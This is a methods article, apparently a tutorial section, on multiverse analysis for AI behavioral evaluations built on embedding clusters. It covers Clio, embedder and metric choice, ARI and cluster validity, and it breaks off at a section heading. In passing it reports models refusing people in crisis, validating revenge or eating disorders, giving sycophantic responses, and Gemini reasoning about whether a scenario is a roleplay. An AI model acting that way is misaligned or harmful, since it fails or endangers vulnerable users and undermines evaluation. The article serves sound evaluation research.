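# Multiverse analysis for behavioral evaluations built on embedding clusters

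## What is a behavioral evaluation built on embedding clusters?

A behavioral evaluation studies what an AI model does, such as which requests it refuses, what it makes up, and how it talks to a user in distress. The evidence is text, often hundreds of thousands of responses. No team can read that many, so many researchers use software to sort them. An embedder, which is a neural network, turns each text into a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. A clustering algorithm then divides the vectors into groups, and the researchers interpret each group as a kind of behavior.

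An evaluation built on embedding clusters takes few resources and can reveal behaviors that nobody thought to test for. But the analyst makes about six choices to get from responses to results, most of which another competent analyst could have made differently. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst runs every defensible combination of choices and checks which findings hold up. A specification is one complete set of choices, from the text that enters the embedder to the final statistic. The multiverse is the set of all specifications that are defensible for the question at hand.

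### One batch of responses, start to finish

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the prompt "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. They wanted to know how many different ideas the 750 short texts contained.

The analyst first has to decide which text to embed. Schaeffer and colleagues embedded the unedited responses. They could also have embedded each response together with its prompt, or had a language model summarize each response as a phrase ("time is a river") and embedded that. An embedding of the full response can reflect its subject, length, format and language. A summary omits most of that information and keeps whatever the analyst told the summarizer to look for.

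The next components are the embedder, here OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and a measure of how far apart two vectors are. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each coordinate. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so it ignores their length. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. If every vector has length one, the squared Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so the two measures rank all pairs in the same order.

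Some analysts then reduce the number of dimensions in the vectors. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. The analyst keeps the first few. UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each point to its nearest neighbors and computes a layout in fewer dimensions that keeps linked points close where possible. This tends to preserve local groupings, but the distances between far-apart groups are not very informative.

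The clustering step produces a partition, which assigns every text to one cluster, or to none if the algorithm allows it. For k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centers, then repeats two steps until nothing changes: it assigns each vector to the nearest center and moves each center to the mean of its vectors. Every text is assigned to a cluster, even if it fits badly, and a different random start can give a different partition. HDBSCAN, a density-based algorithm, finds regions where points are densely packed and keeps the ones that persist as the density threshold rises. The analyst sets a minimum cluster size rather than k, and the algorithm leaves points in sparse regions unassigned, as noise.

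With k-means, the analyst still has to choose k, often by using the silhouette score. For a single point, let *a* be its mean distance to the other members of its own cluster and *b* its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The silhouette is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, so a point with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4 scores 0.25. Scores range from −1 to 1. The analyst averages the scores over all points for each k in a range and keeps the k with the highest average.

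Finally, a language model reads a sample of texts from each cluster and names the cluster. The analyst then counts the texts in each cluster by model and prompt.

Two studies of metaphors for time found different numbers of clusters in similar data. Jiang and colleagues, who introduced the example in 2025, reported two main clusters in a two-dimensional PCA plot of their responses, one in which time is a river and one in which it is a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues disagreed, using the same embedder and nearly the same prompt but newer models. They ran HDBSCAN on the full vectors and found between 6 and 17 clusters for each of the twelve topics they tried. Their two-dimensional plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variance. They also had a language model note what each response compared time to, without using the embedder. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of responses, while weavers appeared in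 13.6%, less often than sculptors and pickpockets. When they ran HDBSCAN on a set of responses that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them, they found five clusters.

### Clio, and how far its makers checked it

The pipeline is modeled on Clio, a system that Anthropic built to learn what people use its Claude models for without having staff read the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) cites similar earlier systems for general text, but it describes every stage except one in enough detail to copy.

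A small, cheap model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads each conversation and answers a question about it in at most two sentences, for instance what the user's overall request is. The choice of question affects every later step, because asking about the user's prompting style instead would place different conversations near each other. The embedder all-mpnet-base-v2 turns each answer into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors into k clusters. The value of k can run to many thousands, but Tamkin and colleagues withhold the exact values because an abuser who knew them could estimate how much coordinated activity would fail to form its own cluster.

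For each cluster, a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sees 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it. It writes a short description and a name of at most ten words that should fit the summaries inside the cluster but not those outside. Claude then groups the clusters into broader ones, level by level. UMAP only draws a map for analysts to browse, and none of the paper's results depend on it. Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81. In a run on a million conversations from October 2024, web and mobile app development accounted for over 10% of use at the top level of the hierarchy.

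Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's output by hand and with synthetic data. In the manual checks, they judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate. They also reviewed 5,904 assignments in 183 clusters and found that, on average, 3% of a cluster's conversations did not clearly belong there. For the synthetic test, they had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second synthetic set, about harmful subjects, accuracy fell to 84%. They attributed this to overlap between some of the topics and to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations.

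In the test that produced the 94%, Clio formed the small clusters unaided, but the researchers supplied the 20 true topics and had Claude file each small cluster under one of them. The result shows that the small clusters are pure enough to file correctly, but not that Clio would have arrived at those 20 topics on its own. When Tamkin and colleagues let Clio build the upper level itself, they compared the outcome with the true topics by eye and found mostly sensible groups and some odd ones. For example, many of the questions about geopolitics landed in a cluster about explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology.

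The synthetic conversations were probably also easier than real ones, since Claude wrote them topic by topic. Tamkin and colleagues write that real conversations form "a continuous manifold of conversation types", which k-means cuts into neighborhoods. If that is right, a reasonable boundary between two clusters may not be the only reasonable one, and an accuracy check on one set of boundaries doesn't show what a different set would have produced. Tamkin and colleagues treat Clio's output as preliminary, a source of leads to follow up.

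### What later studies changed

Clio is still in use. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) is based on a Clio analysis of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations, which produced 891 clusters across 17 conversation attributes. Other groups have kept the same general procedure but replaced its components.

*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a short exploratory project on 100,000 transcripts from Google's Gemini, changed what goes into the embedder. The researchers split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its responses. A language model read one piece at a time and wrote 10 to 20 short "features" of it, such as "Uses emojis" or "Sycophantic response". The researchers then embedded the features, clustered them separately for the three kinds of piece, and had a model name each cluster from 100 random members. Some clusters of thoughts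 are clearly relevant to safety research, such as one in which Gemini considers whether a scenario is real or a roleplay and another in which it gets stuck in an infinite loop. The clusters depend heavily on the model that writes the features, because anything it doesn't mention cannot form a cluster. Its prompt also contained about two dozen example features to guide it.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a safety evaluation in the usual sense. The researchers generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot contributed to severe psychological harm, and played them out with four models: GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3 27B and Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play. GPT-5-mini judged whether each response made the user's situation better, worse or neither. The researchers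 then clustered the 51,693 responses judged to make it worse, embedding each together with the message it answered.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues used nested k-means. They tried every k from 2 to 15 on the whole set and kept the one with the best silhouette score, then did the same inside each cluster with k from 2 to 10. This produced 4 clusters divided into 15 subclusters, and they present the subclusters as distinct failure patterns. GPT-5-mini named each cluster using 10 to 15 sample exchanges and statistics on which models and harm types the cluster contained.

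There is reason to doubt that the fifteen subclusters are fifteen distinct patterns. Three of them have the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress", and two of those three share a parent cluster. They may differ in ways the name doesn't capture, since one is mostly about psychosis and GPT-5 wrote most of another, or k-means may have split one pattern into pieces. The silhouette score can't settle this, because it only shows that the chosen k scored higher than the other values tried. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ran the same procedure on their scenarios, the best k was 2, with a silhouette of only 0.273 out of a maximum of 1. They also argue that the separation visible on a UMAP plot confirms that the harm patterns are more than artifacts of the clustering, but this is weak confirmation because the plot and the clusters come from the same vectors.

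More variants appeared in 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT* compares users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. *FailureScope* groups the benchmark tasks that models fail, and *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* follows long conversations among models.

| Study | What the vector represents | Clustering method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | A model's summary of a conversation | k-means | Up to many thousands of clusters |
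| *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* | A model's short description of one aspect of a transcript piece | Unspecified | 20,000 features |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | The user's message plus the response | Nested k-means | 4 clusters, 15 subclusters |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | The first ten turns of a conversation | k-means with k = 500, then merging | 36 to 53 topics per country |
| *FailureScope* | A task's text plus the record of which models pass it | UMAP, then HDBSCAN | 25 clusters |
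| *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* | Ten rounds of conversation | k-means on vectors of length one | A few clusters per model family |

No two rows have the same entry in the second column, partly because the studies ask different questions, but several studies could reasonably have made the same choice as another. *CALLIOPE* (2026) groups conversations without embeddings and has a language model test the groups, either by finding a planted summary that doesn't belong or by matching summaries to the right cluster description.

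### How much do two partitions agree?

Running the pipeline twice with different choices gives two partitions, and the usual measure of how closely they agree is the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

Suppose two analysts cluster the same ten responses, and each gets two clusters of five. The table shows how many responses the clusters share.

| | Analyst B, cluster 1 | Analyst B, cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
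| Analyst A, cluster 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Analyst A, cluster 2 | 1 | 4 |

Eight of the ten responses match, but most of this 80% agreement is guaranteed. A and B each have two clusters of five, and we pair A's clusters with B's in whichever way gives the most matches, so the match can never fall below 60%.

The ARI gets around this by counting pairs of responses and subtracting what chance would give. Ten responses make 45 pairs. A group of 4 contains 6 pairs, and there are two such groups in the table, so both analysts put the same 12 pairs together. (The cells with a single response contribute none.) Each analyst on their own puts 20 pairs together, 10 in each cluster of five. If B had dealt the responses into two groups of five at random, the expected number of shared pairs would be 20 × 20 / 45, or about 8.9. The maximum is the average of the two analysts' own totals, here 20. Then

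ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected) = (12 − 8.9) / (20 − 8.9) = 0.28.

An 80% match therefore gives an ARI of 0.28, where 1 means identical partitions and 0 means chance agreement. If one more response moves across in each direction, the cells become 3, 2, 2, 3 and the number of shared pairs drops to 8. The ARI is then −0.08, slightly worse than chance, although 60% of the responses still match. The ARI can be computed without pairing cluster names, and it works when the two partitions have different numbers of clusters.

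### Four kinds of claim

Researchers usually use a partition to support a claim about models, and some claims depend on the partition much more than others.

The most modest claim such an evaluation can support is that a behavior exists. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report a cluster of 810 responses, nearly all from Llama, that amount to "I can't help with that" in reply to a person in crisis. Once the cluster has led someone to those responses, they can read them, and the claim no longer depends on the clustering. Anthropic used Clio in the same way when it found a large group of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on one topic. Staff investigated the accounts and removed them. But the lack of a cluster does not show that a behavior is absent. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove absence and is no use for rare behaviors.

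A claim about how often a behavior occurs is accurate only if the cluster's boundary is in the right place, because each text that crosses the boundary changes the number. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that emotional minimization accounts for 35.1% of harmful responses, which is the size of one of their four top-level clusters. The share is 39.6% if it is calculated instead from the three subclusters named "Minimizing Emotional Distress", one of which belongs to a different top-level cluster. The percentage also depends on the denominator. The 18,150 responses that make up 35.1% of the harmful ones are 13% of all the responses that GPT-5-mini judged.

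Other claims compare how often two models show a behavior. A badly placed cluster boundary may have little effect on the comparison if it errs equally for both models. The effect is large if the embedder has picked up each model's writing style, because a cluster can then reflect little more than one model's phrasing. Two subclusters in the psychological-risk study raise this suspicion. Both fall under escalating aggression and consist mainly of responses to homicide scenarios. Their descriptions are also hard to tell apart, since one is about validating anger and revenge and the other about validating frustration and aggression. Gemma wrote 74% of one, and Sao10K Euryale wrote 59.6% of the other. The two models could be failing in different ways, or in the same way but with different writing styles, and the clusters alone are not enough to determine which.

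Last, a study may claim that a behavior is associated with some feature of the prompt. The most important question is then whether the vector already encoded that feature. In the psychological-risk study, 94.3% of the cluster on enabling eating disorders comes from anorexia scenarios. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues embedded each response together with the user's message, so texts about food would have been near each other almost regardless of how the models replied. Clio avoids one version of this problem, perhaps by accident, because it writes all its summaries in English. When Tamkin and colleagues report that Japanese conversations discuss elder care more often than average, the shared language cannot be what grouped those conversations.

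*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* separates prompts from responses more fully. The model that described each response had no access to the prompt, and the researchers clustered prompt features and response features separately. They then used logistic regression, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, to predict each of the 1,000 most common thought and response clusters from the features of the user's turns. This mostly failed, and the clusters it could predict were mostly obvious ones, such as Portuguese in the response after Portuguese in the prompt.

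## How much do the embedder and the distance metric change the result?

Large differences between models usually persist when the embedder changes. Rankings, small effects and the membership of individual clusters are less dependable, and the choice of text to embed can matter more than the embedder itself. The distance metric often matters least. On vectors of length one, cosine and Euclidean distance give every text the same neighbors, so switching between them may only repeat the same analysis.

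### Why embedders disagree

Developers typically train an embedder on pairs of texts that belong together. Training moves the two vectors of each pair closer and pushes unrelated vectors apart, so texts tend to end up close together if they are related in the same way as the training pairs. Developers might pair questions with passages that answer them for a search engine, even if the two share few words, or sentences with their paraphrases for duplicate detection.

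*Situating Sentence Embedders with Nearest Neighbor Overlap* (2019) illustrates how embedders can rank the same sentences differently. An embedder based only on which words occur gives "Mary gave the book to John" and "John gave the book to Mary" the maximum similarity. Another embedder may place the first sentence closer to "Mary gave the dictionary to John" than to the second. The paper proposes a measure of this disagreement that needs no labels. The analyst lists a text's nearest neighbors under each embedder, calculates the share that the two lists have in common, and averages that share over many texts. If lists of ten have four texts in common on average, the overlap is 0.4. With lists of ten from two unrelated rankings of 10,000 texts, it would be about 0.001.

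An embedder's training objective can determine whether a statistic works at all. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether common diversity measures correctly ranked sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known diversity, such as sets drawn from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics. With the embedder MiniLM, the most popular measure, the mean distance between all pairs, did badly at detecting both more topics and a more even spread over topics. It did reasonably on both with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, while with a similarly sized E5 model it did well on evenness but badly on the number of topics. With an embedder trained to respond to writing style, none of the measures captured diversity of meaning, as Su and colleagues had expected. Most of their other findings held across the three embedders that target meaning.

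Some embedders also take an instruction or prefix along with the text. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) used one such embedder to measure the semantic diversity of model outputs. Its main finding was that diversity rises with entropy rate, which is how unpredictable the text is per token (a word or piece of a word). Changing the prefix from one meant for search documents to one meant for clustering left this association positive. This is mildly reassuring about prefixes, but the check covered only one embedder and one regression.

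Truncation can distort the result more. As *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) notes, all-mpnet-base-v2, the embedder in Clio, ignores everything after 384 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 characters of English. BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B accept 8,192 tokens. The limit doesn't affect Clio's two-sentence summaries, but it can hide behavior that appears late in a full response. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) found that 6.8% of outputs written without a topic fall into repeating a phrase. In Qwen's outputs, the repetition begins after 6,314 characters on average, so an embedder that stops at 384 tokens would miss most of these loops. DeepSeek's loops begin after 2,972 characters on average, so a cutoff between the two averages could make the models look more different than they are.

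An embedding also carries information about which model wrote the text. Kwon and Zou trained a logistic regression to predict the source of a single output from its embedding. It identified the correct model family out of four 80.4% of the time, and the correct model out of sixteen 49.6% of the time. Some of this accuracy must come from subject matter, because topics differ between the families, so the result doesn't isolate style. But clusters formed from these embeddings will tend to separate the models even if nobody intended them to.

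The language and format of the text also affect the clusters. *RAILS* (Oliya, Sawczuk and Białobrzeski, 2026) describes more than a year of clustering customer-support tickets with an embedder. Messaging transcripts, summaries of voice calls and less-resourced languages clustered poorly when the embedder wasn't tuned for them. A behavioral evaluation could have the same problem if the language model answers in several languages.

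### When the behavior is fainter than the topic

Flattery changes a response much less than topic does. Suppose changing the topic from poetry to taxes shifts a response's embedding by 0.6, and changing the tone from frank to flattering shifts it by 0.2 in a perpendicular direction. We then use k-means to group four responses, one for each combination, into two clusters. K-means is designed to minimize the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster centers. Splitting by topic gives a sum of 0.04 and splitting by flattery gives 0.36, so k-means splits by topic. Raising k may not separate flattering responses from frank ones, because k-means will tend to separate sonnets from haiku first if those differ by more than 0.2.

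A different embedder may not help either. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) tested whether cosine distance can detect that two solutions to a math problem take different approaches, using two general-purpose embedders and two built for code. With all four, the distance did not reliably capture differences in approach beyond coarse surface differences. An analyst who found that the four agreed might have called the result robust, even though they all failed to capture the same thing.

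Changing what the vector represents did help in another study of math solutions. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) clustered 1,000 worked solutions to grade-school problems in three ways. An ordinary embedder grouped them by content: time and distance, money, and counting objects. The researchers then told an embedder that accepts instructions to represent each text by its "step by step reasoning style", but the groups were again about time, money and counting.

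For their third attempt, Jiang, Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a language model's internal activity as a long list of features, most of them zero for any given token. Each feature tends to match something a person can name. They ran the texts through Llama 3.3 70B and recorded each feature's highest value in each text. They kept the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning", reduced each to present or absent, and clustered the texts by how many features they shared. One cluster contained solutions organized by words like "First" and "Then", another contained solutions with explanations that used "so" and "since", and the last contained solutions that went straight through the calculations.

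These clusters were only slightly tighter than random groups of texts by the ordinary embedder's distances, with z-scores between −2.4 and −4.3, compared with −16 to −46 for the clusters based on content. They were also fairly indistinct. A language model given only the cluster descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to their original clusters, compared with more than 93% for two of the three content clusters.

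In the same study, a search for "model stuck in repetitive loop" returned a text about loops with the ordinary embedder and a text that was itself stuck in a loop with sparse-autoencoder features. The second kind of match is nearly always the right one for a behavioral evaluation.

With sparse autoencoders, though, the analyst has to name the behavior in advance to choose the features, which gives up some of the appeal of clustering. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features also had no label. Jiang, Sun and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire, the company that built the autoencoder, removed many features related to harm. A safety evaluation might need those features.

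A summary like Clio's works similarly but is simpler. If the summary answers "How does the assistant respond to the user's work?", flattery becomes the subject of the text and any decent embedder can group responses by it, though the summarizer can miss cases. A list of short extracted features separates behaviors that a summary would blend, but each response then belongs to several clusters, and its share of the total depends on how many features the extractor produced for it.

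Even embedding "the raw response" involves decisions. Kwon and Zou cut each output at the point where it began to repeat itself and embedded the rest. This is sensible, but the cut affected 10.3% of Qwen's outputs and only 1.9% of DeepSeek's, so it could alter a comparison between them. Another option is to keep the raw responses and subtract from each vector the mean vector of all responses to the same prompt. This removes most of the information about topic, but also any behavior that every model shows on that prompt, so it suits comparing models but not estimating how common a behavior is.

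### What survives a change of embedder

The best evidence that results hold when the embedder changes concerns large gaps. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) measured how much more alike a model's repeated answers are than people's answers in 13 languages. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the gap in similarity was 0.200 and was positive in every language. With BGE-M3, it was also positive in every language, and in 285 of the 299 combinations of model and language. The paper also compared answers without an embedder, by the four-character sequences they share, and the gap was 0.141 and again positive in every language. This check is the most convincing because embedders could share a flaw that counting character sequences does not have.

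Two studies of diversity found similar results with different embedders. *One Model, Many Modes* scored 60 experimental conditions with three embedders, and the diversity scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 despite the embedders' very different truncation limits. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether rephrasing a prompt makes the answers more varied. With text-embedding-3-small, each of five new phrasings produced more varied answers than the original in 79.6% to 91.7% of 108 comparisons. With Google's embeddinggemma-300m, the range was 81.5% to 96.3%.

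The answers to finer questions depend more on the embedder. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tested whether models that write differently also fail on different questions. Three embedders ranked 703 pairs of models by semantic distance in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. The paper also tested whether semantic distance adds anything to its own measure of difference, which uses a general-purpose compression program. Semantic distance added something with the weakest embedder, but its contribution fell towards zero with the two stronger ones. A researcher who had tried only the weakest embedder could have reached a different conclusion, even though the three largely agreed about which models are alike.

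*QOuLiPo* (2026), a study of literary texts, shows that one statistic can be stable across embedders while another computed from the same network is not. The study linked each point in a text's embedding to its nearest neighbors and computed two statistics from the resulting network. The first, the size of the largest set of points with no links among them as a share of all points, stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 for every combination of four texts and three embedders. The second ranged from 0.118 to 0.706, and its ranking of the texts changed with the embedder.

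None of these swaps reversed a main finding about language models. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers often run such checks after settling on a result, and a team whose result disappeared under a second embedder would probably have written a different paper.

Leaderboards are only a partial guide to which embedder to trust. *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations* (2026) ranked 32 embedders by how well they matched the way people arranged texts. This ranking correlated at 0.62 with the embedders' ranking on the Danish part of MMTEB, a standard benchmark, and the best models on the two lists differed. The study also used ARI to compare each embedder's clusters with each participant's, with the agreement between participants as the human benchmark. A behavioral evaluation could copy this design by having two people sort a few hundred responses.

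### Three checks and how far they reach

Kwon and Zou checked by eye whether their maps depended on the embedder. They collected 256,000 outputs from 16 models, embedded them with Qwen3-Embedding-8B and mapped them with UMAP. They then redrew the maps using Llama-embed-nemotron-8b and judged them "strikingly similar", with GPT-OSS still concentrated on science and technology, Llama on the liberal arts, and DeepSeek on religion.

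A comparison like this can show that the broad arrangement of topics doesn't depend on one embedder, but not that each text keeps the same neighbors, because thousands of points can change places without visibly changing the map. Kwon and Zou also changed UMAP's number of neighbors from 5 to 8 to make the maps easier to compare, so they didn't vary the embedder alone. Both embedders are also related to model families under study, one to Qwen and the other to Llama. The test would have been much stronger with a third, unrelated embedder and a measure of neighbor overlap.

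This criticism does not apply to their main percentages, which do not come from the embeddings. GPT-OSS-120B labeled each output by topic, and it labeled 27.1% of the GPT-OSS outputs as programming. The relevant check for this number is to change the labeler. On a sample of 32,768 outputs, pairs of the three labelers chose the same category 72% to 75% of the time, and all three agreed on 63% of outputs. With each labeler, programming and mathematics together made up more than half of GPT-OSS's output.

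*RAILS* presents evidence that the choice of embedder hardly matters, at least in one design. In Oliya and colleagues' system, the embedder only finds the five existing labels closest to each text. A language model then reuses one of them, writes a new label or marks the text as noise. The researchers compared the results with known categories using normalized mutual information (NMI), which measures how much information two partitions share, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Switching among three embedders changed the average score across six benchmarks by about one point or less. Switching the language model from Amazon's Nova Lite to Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised it from 64.1 to 74.8.

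Some individual results shift more than the averages. On a benchmark of relations between entities, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigning the labels, the ARI (also multiplied by 100) was 46.2 with one embedder and 40.8 with another, a difference much larger than the variation between runs. Chance agreement also inflates NMI, which doesn't correct for it. For example, k-means on a benchmark of scientific papers scored an NMI of 24.7 but an ARI of 0.1.

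More importantly, the result does not carry over to ordinary embedding clusters. If the embedder in *RAILS* fails to retrieve the right label, the language model can still write it, but k-means has no later step that could correct the embedder's error. Oliya and colleagues ran k-means for comparison, but with only one embedder, so their experiment cannot show how much the k-means results would have changed with another. It does show that when a language model makes the assignments, the language model becomes the choice to vary.

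An earlier paper, *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations* (Wayland, Coupette and Rieck, 2024), introduced PRESTO to measure variation in the embeddings themselves. PRESTO compares the overall shapes of vector spaces. It projects the vectors into a few dimensions, grows a ball around each point, and records the radii at which separate groups join and at which loops appear and fill in. The distance between two spaces is the difference between their records. To find how sensitive the shape is to one choice, PRESTO holds the other choices fixed, calculates the variance as that one changes, averages the results over all settings of the others, and takes the square root.

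Wayland and colleagues applied this mostly to image-generating networks. Networks that performed about equally well often had quite different spaces. In one architecture, the effect of changing a setting depended heavily on the other settings, which is a good reason to run combinations of choices instead of changing one at a time. They also compared six text embedders on abstracts from four datasets, and PRESTO clearly separated the four small models from the two large ones, by OpenAI and Mistral.

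PRESTO has a serious gap for clustering because it doesn't account for which text is where in the embedding space. Two embedders could produce spaces of identical shape but put different responses in every cluster. Neighbor overlap, or the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the two partitions, would detect this.

### Cosine or Euclidean distance?

For any two vectors x and y, expanding the squared Euclidean distance gives

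‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2 x·y.

If both vectors have length one, the first two terms are each 1, and the dot product x·y is the cosine of the angle θ between them. So

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ = 2(1 − cos θ),

which is twice the cosine distance. A pair with a cosine of 0.8 has a cosine distance of 0.2 and a Euclidean distance of √0.4, or about 0.63. Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, gives the same derivation and points out that a search for nearest neighbors must therefore return the same texts under either metric.

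Crossing five embedders with four values of k and two metrics gives 40 specifications. If the metric changes nothing, only 20 of them are distinct, and agreement among all 40 is no stronger evidence than agreement among those 20. If the analyst varies the metric for only some of the embedders, those embedders count double in any summary. The analyst can easily check whether the metric changes anything by computing the lengths of the vectors, and then the ARI between the partitions from the two metrics.

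Identical neighbors can still produce different clusters, because some algorithms use the size of the distances, not just their order. The linkage methods in the table start with each text in its own cluster and repeatedly merge the two closest clusters. Single linkage measures the distance between two clusters by their nearest pair of members, complete linkage by their farthest pair, and average linkage by the mean over all pairs.

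| Method, on vectors of length one | Effect of switching between cosine and Euclidean distance |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | None |
| Single or complete linkage | Same merges, at different heights |
| HDBSCAN | Same hierarchy, but the scores for how long clusters persist change, so it may keep different ones |
| Average linkage | Can merge different clusters |
| k-means | Can move texts near a boundary, if the cosine version rescales its centers to length one |
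| Silhouette | Different values, and possibly a different best k |

This can happen with average linkage. Suppose a response is at cosine distances of 0.2 and 0.4 from the two members of a cluster, and 0.295 from a single other response. Its mean cosine distance to the cluster is 0.3, so it joins the single response. The corresponding Euclidean distances are 0.632 and 0.894 to the cluster members, with a mean of 0.763, and 0.768 to the single response, so under Euclidean distance it joins the cluster instead. Squared Euclidean distance gives the same result as cosine distance because it is twice the cosine distance.

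The silhouette has the same problem. The last section's example, a point with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, scores 0.25. If those are cosine distances and the analyst switches to Euclidean, the score drops to about 0.13, even though the embeddings are unchanged. (This calculation is exact if the point is equally far from all the members of each cluster.) Silhouettes from studies that used different metrics are therefore not comparable.

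How the analyst summarizes the distances can matter more than the metric. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) compared ways of getting language models to produce varied ideas. Having the model plan five broad directions and then telling it to stand out from other likely answers scored best on the mean distance between all pairs. But showing the model earlier ideas and asking for something different scored best on each idea's distance to its nearest neighbor. Both rankings used cosine distance. They can differ because a broad pool of ideas can still contain many near-duplicates, which only the nearest-neighbor summary penalizes.

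### Crowded vectors and hubs

The metrics really do diverge when vectors differ in length. Some embedders return such vectors, and some common corrections create them.

One reason for a correction is that embeddings often all point in roughly the same direction (anisotropy). Suppose every vector is the sum of a shared part of length 0.8 and a perpendicular part of length 0.6 that is specific to the text. If the specific parts of two texts have a cosine of c, the full vectors have a cosine of 0.64 + 0.36c. Two texts with nothing in common (c = 0) would then have a cosine of 0.64, so a rule that treats every pair above 0.6 as similar would accept them.

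The usual correction is to center the vectors by subtracting their mean. Centering changes cosines but not Euclidean distances, because it moves every point by the same amount. In the example, if the specific parts average out to zero, the cosine after centering is c. Centering keeps the pairs in the same order in the example only because every text has the same amount of the shared part. Real texts have different amounts, so centering can change which texts are neighbors under cosine distance.

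Whitening also rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. This changes both cosine and Euclidean distances and amplifies directions in which the vectors originally varied little, which could contain flattery or only noise. Centering and whitening are therefore worth testing as alternatives, unlike a switch from cosine to Euclidean distance on vectors of length one.

Hubs are texts that appear among the nearest neighbors of unusually many others. If we list the ten nearest neighbors of every text, the average text appears in exactly ten lists. When the vectors have many dimensions, a few texts may appear in hundreds of lists and many in none. Methods that start from neighbor lists, such as UMAP, can then place unrelated responses close together around a hub. Counting how many lists each text appears in takes a few lines of code.

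Su and colleagues mention crowding and hubs as possible reasons why their diversity measures did worse on real sentences than on simulated vectors. The correlation between mean pairwise distance and the true order, for example, fell by about half. But they did not measure crowding or hubs, and noise in their topic labels could also have contributed. One author checked 750 sentences and found that about 18% were not about their assigned topic.

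### Is cosine similarity arbitrary?

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic objection. They studied recommender systems that learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a user's choices from the dot product of the two. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by four and dividing the first coordinate of every user by four changes the angles between items but leaves all the dot products, and therefore all the predictions, the same. For example, items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. After the change they are at (4, 1) and (4, −1), with a cosine of 0.88.

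Whether this freedom remains after training depends on the penalty that keeps the learned numbers small. One common penalty applies to the product of the user and item matrices, which rescaling does not change, so it does not favor any scale. Steck and colleagues show that, in a model with no limit on its dimensions, one permitted scale gives every pair of different items a similarity of exactly zero. Another common penalty applies to each matrix separately and gives a single solution, though not necessarily a good one. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five known clusters, several reasonable scales produced very different patterns of similarity.

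They expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but they did not test any. Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from training on one quantity and then measuring another. According to Bouhsine, many text embedders, including those in the popular sentence-transformers library, set vectors to length one during training. Rescaling a coordinate would then change the angles that training optimizes, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. Bouhsine concedes that setting the lengths to one after training does not fix an embedder trained some other way.

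One proof in the reply has too strong a conclusion, that no rescaling of the coordinates can keep all the vectors at length one. For example, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 both keep length one when the first coordinate is multiplied by √1.5 and the second by √0.5, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. This is very unlikely with thousands of text vectors pointing in many directions, so the reply still holds in practice.

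A published embedder gives the same cosines every time, whether or not they are arbitrary. If they are partly arbitrary, another embedder that does its training task equally well will give different ones. An analyst concerned about this should therefore add a second embedder with different training data and a different base model, since a second distance metric on the same vectors would not address the problem.

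## How much do dimensionality reduction, cluster count and random seed change the result?

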